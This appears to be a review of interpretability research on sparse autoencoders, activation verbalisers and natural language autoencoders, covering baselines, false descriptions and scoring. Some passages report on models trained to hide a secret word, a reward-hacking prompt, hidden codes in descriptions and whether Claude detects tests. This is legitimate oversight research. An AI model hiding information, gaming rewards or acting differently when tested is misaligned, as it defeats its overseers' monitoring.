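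The last row shows the opposite pattern. In this test, researchers remove the features for one class, such as dentists, and measure whether only the classifier for that class gets worse. Karvonen and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from the result because the random model's classifiers start from a lower accuracy. But a lower starting accuracy doesn't obviously explain the result, since it leaves less accuracy to lose. The random model's classifiers may instead rely on particular words, which single-token features make easy to remove.

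Their label test used detection instead of fuzzing, which may be one reason they found a slight difference in label accuracy. Their dictionary size, model and layer also differed from those in most of Heap and colleagues' experiments.

Other researchers had raised similar objections to the first version of Heap and colleagues' paper. In the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one reply argues that single-token features are the easiest to label automatically, which would explain the similar scores. Another reply blames how researchers evaluate SAEs and predicts that features from random networks would look much worse on inspection. The entropy results support both replies.

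Board games may be a better test because their concepts are further from the input. A knight fork, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once, doesn't correspond to any single move in the game's record, so a random network can't produce a feature for it just by passing along information about one token. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in a trained chess model than in a random one.

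### Measures that respond to training

Some newer measures concern how features relate to each other. In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained one SAE on the input of a feedforward layer and another on its output. With 32 features active on each side, there are 1,024 slopes (32 × 32), each measuring how much one output feature changes with one input feature. If the features match the layer's own computation, most slopes should be close to zero, because each output feature should depend on only a few input features.

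More slopes were close to zero in trained Pythia models than in re-randomised ones. The difference was fairly small for ordinary SAEs but large for SAEs trained with a penalty on large slopes. This suggests that the trained layers contain simple connections that ordinary SAEs mostly miss. The penalty hardly changed the label scores.

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, need only the decoder. When features outnumber dimensions they overlap, so a linear readout of one feature also picks up some of the others. They compare the smallest interference a dictionary allows with the theoretical minimum for *F* features in *d* dimensions:

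*R* = *d* / (*F*(*F* − *d*)) × (Σ 1/*h*ᵢ − *F*)

Here *h*ᵢ is the feature's leverage, which is 1 if no combination of the other features equals its direction, and less than 1 otherwise. The leverages always add up to *d*, and *R* is 1 when they are all equal.

For example, three features spaced 120 degrees apart in a plane each have a leverage of 2/3. The mean of 1/*h*ᵢ is 1.5, so *R* = 2/3 × 1.5 = 1. If one feature points along the first axis and two along the second, the leverages are 1, 1/2 and 1/2. The mean of 1/*h*ᵢ is then 5/3, so *R* = 2/3 × 5/3 ≈ 1.11. A high *R* means that the features are more concentrated in some directions than in others.

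Purely random dictionaries had values between 1.0000 and 1.0005. SAEs trained on a randomly initialised model had values between 1.0038 and 1.0065, and in all ten layers compared, the value was lower for the random model's SAE than for the trained model's. But the lowest value among 40 published matrices, including 24 SAE decoders, was 1.0055, which is within the range for the random model. The measure can therefore be used to compare matched SAEs, but no fixed cut-off separates trained from random. It also can't show whether any particular feature is meaningful.

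*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for features in a model's raw coordinates instead of training an SAE, and this method gives a clearer separation.

The researchers ran the same search on randomly initialised copies of three models. It found none of the 175 candidate features in the random copies of Qwen 3.5 4B and Gemma 3 4B, and 11 in that of Mistral 7B. Average scores were 0.60 to 0.68 for the random models and 0.76 to 0.84 for the trained ones, where 0.5 is chance. The researchers attribute the random models' above-chance scores to the fact that similar input embeddings stay similar after random projections, which also preserves single-token features in Pythia.

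### What a high score is worth

Suppose 85% of features from a trained model and 80% of features from a random model pass a label test. A feature from the trained model is then only 85/80 ≈ 1.06 times as likely to pass, so passing is almost no evidence that training produced the feature. The controls therefore show that a high score does not prove a discovery about the model. The artificial data show this more directly for explained variance, because the SAEs scored well with features that the researchers knew were wrong.

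However, equal scores don't show that the features are equally good. If a test scores a feature for "trainers" as highly as one for an abstract concept, we can't use it to tell whether a dictionary contains the abstract concept. Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs learn nothing extra from trained models, and Korznikov and colleagues criticize the evaluations rather than SAEs in general. The probing, chess and slope results all suggest that SAEs pick up something the models learned in training.

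Evidence for an individual feature can come from its effect on later layers. The 2023 article describes a feature that responds to DNA sequences and makes tokens such as "AGT" more likely. Removing it makes the model worse at predicting the rest of a sequence. The SAE wasn't trained on the later layers, so a sensible effect there can't be just a pattern in the text.

Causal editing experiments need baselines too, since even an SAE with a frozen encoder scored 0.64 on them. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three baselines on the same data as any new SAE, repeating the comparison with several seeds where possible, and judging the gap between the SAE and the baselines separately on each test.

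## Free-text descriptions in place of a fixed dictionary

Every reference dictionary so far has been a fixed set of entries, so a reading can't include anything outside that set, as when the Jacobian lens returned "black" for "blackmail". A language model can write any sentence, so some researchers insert an activation into a language model and have the model describe it in words. They call this model an activation verbaliser. The target model is the model that produced the activation.

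Free-text descriptions still depend on a reference, which is what the verbaliser has learned about the world and about what texts usually contain. The verbaliser can write a sensible description from that knowledge even when the activation doesn't support it.

### An activation placed in another prompt

Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, do this without training the verbaliser:

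1. Run the target model on a text and save the activation at one layer and position.
2. Write a second prompt with a placeholder, such as "Tell me facts about X".
3. Run a model, usually the same one, on the second prompt and replace the activation at the placeholder with the saved one.
4. Let the model continue, and read what it writes.

The logit lens is a special case of inserting a saved activation back into a model. The activation goes into the last layer, so only the unembedding matrix is left to apply. Inserting it at an earlier layer lets the model describe it in whole phrases. For the last token of "Alexander the Great", the descriptions changed across the layers from Great Britain to the Great Depression and finally to Alexander.

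The activation is all the verbaliser receives from the original text, but the verbaliser's remaining layers can add information to it. A correct description therefore doesn't prove that the activation contained everything in the description, as Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge.

### Training on questions and answers

LatentQA trains a language model, called the verbaliser, to read middle-layer activations in its input, which an ordinary model has never had to do. According to Barez and colleagues, an off-the-shelf language model writes a prompt that gives the target model some attribute, such as a persona, and also writes a question and answer about that attribute. The verbaliser then learns to answer the question from the target model's activations.

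Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, added yes/no classification tasks and the task of predicting the text before or after an activation, for about a million examples in all. They insert an activation *v* by adding it to the activation *h* at a placeholder:

*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ · *v* / ‖*v*‖

If *h* has length 5 and *v* is (6, 8), which has length 10, the formula adds (3, 4). The verbaliser therefore receives the direction of *v* but not its length. In one test, the target models had learned to give hints about a secret word without stating it. The verbaliser named the word 21% of the time, while the best earlier method that used the models' internals did so 4% of the time.

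### The same questions without the activation

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested whether a verbaliser needs the activation. They used six sets of factual questions from earlier evaluations, such as which currency a country uses or which sport an athlete plays. The target model and the verbaliser were copies of the same model. For the baseline, they gave the model the original text and the question, but no activations.

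| What the answering model received | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, after LatentQA training | 64% | 61% |
| One activation, with Patchscopes | 38% | 27% |
| Only the text | 64% | 68% |

On these questions, a high score is therefore no evidence that a verbaliser reveals anything beyond the text, which the researcher already has.

A verbaliser could get its score by reconstructing the input text from the activations and then answering using facts stored in its own weights. To test this, Li and colleagues trained a separate model to reconstruct the text from Llama's activations. An ordinary Llama that received only the reconstructed text again averaged about 64%. This result shows that verbalisers could reach their score this way, but not that they do.

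Using a different model as the verbaliser might separate the two models' knowledge. Li and colleagues trained Ministral to answer questions about Llama's activations, but it averaged only about 8%. Ministral could answer most of the questions from the text, so it seems to have had trouble identifying the country or athlete from another model's activations. The test therefore couldn't show which model's knowledge a working verbaliser uses.

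### Facts that only one model has learned

Li and colleagues then trained target models on biographies of invented people. In one version, the people's countries, foods and other attributes were invented too. A verbaliser that hadn't learned these facts got none of them right with either method. In another version, the attributes were real but shuffled, so they no longer fitted the people's names. The verbaliser's answers matched the original, stereotypical attributes better than they matched the ones the target model had learned.

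In the reverse test, the verbaliser had learned the facts and the target model hadn't. A LatentQA verbaliser was right 27% of the time on average, compared with 24% when both models had learned the facts, so the target model's knowledge made no visible difference. Guessing accounts for part of both figures, because each question had at most ten possible answers.

What the verbaliser learned in training acts as a hidden reference. Suppose an activation contains the name Maria Silva but no information about food. The verbaliser can recover the name and then add whatever food it associates with such a name. A verbaliser trained on other biographies would give a different answer for the same activation, just as the label of neuron 239 changed with the image set. Researchers could read the list of labels in that case, but they can't list everything a verbaliser has learned. Using a copy of the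 target model as the verbaliser makes the problem harder to notice, because the two models have learned mostly the same information.

Karvonen and colleagues got a better result on their own version of the shuffled test. Their verbaliser had not learned the facts, and the prompt contained only a person's name. It answered about 14% of the questions correctly for three open models (about 5% without training) and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. Often only three to five of the 100 people shared an attribute, so a random guess would rarely be right, and the verbaliser must have recovered some of the target model's knowledge.

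Asking the verbaliser the same question repeatedly also helps. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) reports another test with secret words, in which single answers were right 46.6% of the time. In cases where at least eight of ten answers agreed, 94.3% were right, but these made up only 19.4% of all cases. The answers can also agree and still be wrong, if the verbaliser's own knowledge produces the same error every time.

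### Describing an activation and rebuilding it

LatentQA needs questions with known answers. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders avoid this by checking whether a second model can rebuild the activation from its description. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe the training:

1. The verbaliser, a copy of the target model, receives an activation in place of one token's embedding and writes a description of four or five short passages.
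2. The reconstructor, another copy that stops at the layer the activation came from, reads only the description and returns a vector.
3. Training adjusts the reconstructor to bring this vector closer to the original activation. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that make the distance small.

They score the result by the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − E‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² / E‖*h* − *h̄*‖²

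where *h* is the activation, *ĥ* is the rebuilt one and *h̄* is the average activation. Suppose there are only two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), and each has a squared distance of 0.5 from it. If the reconstructor returns (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7), each squared error is 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18, so the FVE is 1 − 0.18/0.5 = 0.64. Always returning the average would score 0. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

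The formula compares only vectors, so the text in between doesn't have to mean anything. In some early runs, the descriptions became garbled while the FVE rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. They ask Claude to identify what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of a text. This initial training alone gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. During reinforcement learning, a penalty keeps the verbaliser's writing close to what it learned from the summaries. As a result, Claude's guesses about another model's processing become part of the reference.

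The method also takes a lot of compute. Reinforcement learning for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 GPUs, and the verbaliser generates about 500 tokens for each activation. The Jacobian lens takes less compute, so it is an alternative for a first look.

### Invented details and how Anthropic checks them

The descriptions often contain false details. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, the description of an activation from a rhyme about a rabbit quotes the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the text. Claims about a text's theme are more reliable. For Claude Opus 4.6, about 64% of them were correct, compared with 28% of claims about named people or things and 24% about other details.

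Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the descriptions in several ways:

- They deleted single claims and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims did more damage on average than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to judge individual claims.
- They compared descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Claims that appeared in several of them were more likely to be true.
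- They paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their passages and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so the two models probably weren't relying on a code hidden in the wording.
- They edited a description, rebuilt both versions and pushed the target model's activation along the difference. Replacing words about a rabbit with words about a mouse changed the end of Claude's rhyme about half of the time.

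Anthropic advises reading the descriptions for their themes and confirming findings by other methods. In one case, an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began, so the researchers suspected faulty training data. They then found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

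### Starting from false descriptions

A later study on Qwen2.5-7B tested how much the result depends on Claude's starting summaries. The researchers kept the training method the same and changed only the prompt that produces the summaries.

In one variant, every summary ended with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage. Reinforcement learning removed the sentence within 100 steps, presumably because it took up space without helping the reconstructor. In another, Claude expressed a love of Carthage throughout its summaries, and only 0.6% of descriptions still mentioned the city after 200 steps. The training can therefore remove a bias unrelated to the activation.

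In another variant, Claude had to write false statements related to each text. The researchers then used Claude Opus 4.8 to judge how many claims in the finished descriptions were true of the text.

| Starting summaries | FVE before reinforcement learning | FVE after | True claims before | True claims after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

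The two autoencoders rebuilt activations almost equally well, although one's descriptions contained about ten times as many true claims as the other's. Training made the ordinary autoencoder's descriptions less accurate even as their fraction of variance explained (FVE) rose. For a text about using a squat machine, the ordinary autoencoder's description was about marketing for exercise equipment for elderly people, and the other's was about a book on exercise. Both descriptions correctly quoted the final token, "exer".

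That token may explain much of the result. Even when Claude was supposed to write only false statements, it usually quoted the end of the text correctly. An autoencoder whose starting summaries covered only the end of the text reached an FVE of 0.67. A few true words may therefore be enough for a good score, whatever the rest of the description contains. The percentages may not hold for larger models, because the study used a small model and a fifth of Anthropic's training documents, and the descriptions for Opus 4.6 were much more accurate.

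### What a good reconstruction guarantees

A high FVE shows that the reconstructor can get enough information from the description to approximate the activation. It doesn't show that the sentences are true, as a simple argument makes clear:

1. Take a verbaliser and a reconstructor with a high FVE.
2. Swap the words "cat" and "dog" in everything the verbaliser writes.
3. Swap them back just before the reconstructor reads the text.
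4. The reconstructor receives the same text as before, so the FVE is unchanged. But every description of a text about cats is now about dogs.

The starting summaries and the penalty on changes in style make such a code less likely, but neither rewards truth. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found such codes in small models trained on artificial stories and market scenes. In all five standard runs, the reconstruction came to depend on false wording. A separately trained reconstructor depended on it much less, so the code was largely specific to the original pair.

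In a released autoencoder for Qwen, Dingeto found that changing a specific claim to a false alternative noticeably worsened the reconstruction for only about 2% of 1,517 claims. This is a lower limit, because the test can miss claims that matter. Paraphrasing lowered the reconstruction score only slightly, but masking the content words lowered it drastically. The general topic therefore seems to affect the score much more than the specific facts.

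*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) used a reconstructor to compare candidate descriptions of an activation. The autoencoder's own description scored better than descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. It scored better than versions of itself with one claim made false in only 60.2% of 35 comparisons, with a standard error of 6.7 points, which is hard to distinguish from guessing. Denamganaï assumed that the original descriptions were true, but many of their claims may already have been false, which could explain part of the low score.

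A description can be useful even when it contains false claims. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, tested four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. The text contradicted or didn't support between 76% and 93% of the claims in their descriptions. Yet a language model given only the description could pick the text's real continuation from ten options 97% to 99% of the time. When Lek and colleagues trained their own autoencoders, false and unsupported claims became more common as the FVE rose, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate stayed roughly constant.

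The score can also fail to reward true information. Suppose an activation *h* of length 1 is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. A description that narrows this to right or left is informative, but it doesn't lower the expected error. For any rebuilt vector *u* of length 1, the squared error is 2 − 2(*h* · *u*). The possible directions average to zero both before and after the description, so the expected error is 2 either way. Lek and colleagues instead reward descriptions that help a model remove noise from the activation. Their descriptions remained useful, and unsupported claims increased less during training.

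Claims about what an activation does are harder to check than claims about the text. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, give the example of a model asked to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both identify Texas, and a reconstructor might recover the activation equally well from either. But only the first phrase explains why the model answered "Austin". The deletion experiments don't settle this, because they covered only claims about the text.

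Intervening on the activation is a better test of a description, although it may not confirm every word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a prompt that rewarded Claude for giving even numbers when the user asked for odd ones. They changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and pushed Claude's activation along the resulting difference, and Claude gave odd numbers more often. They interpret this as evidence that the description captured a belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that the intervention could have the same effect if the activation represented the instructions or a tendency towards a particular answer.

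The same difficulty affects one of Anthropic's main uses of the method, finding out whether Claude suspects it is being tested. Descriptions mentioned a test more often in evaluations than in ordinary use, and usually less often when researchers made the prompts more realistic. This is good evidence that the descriptions track some difference between tests and real use. But as Šekrst and Geld point out, an activation that represented only how artificial a prompt looks would produce the same pattern.
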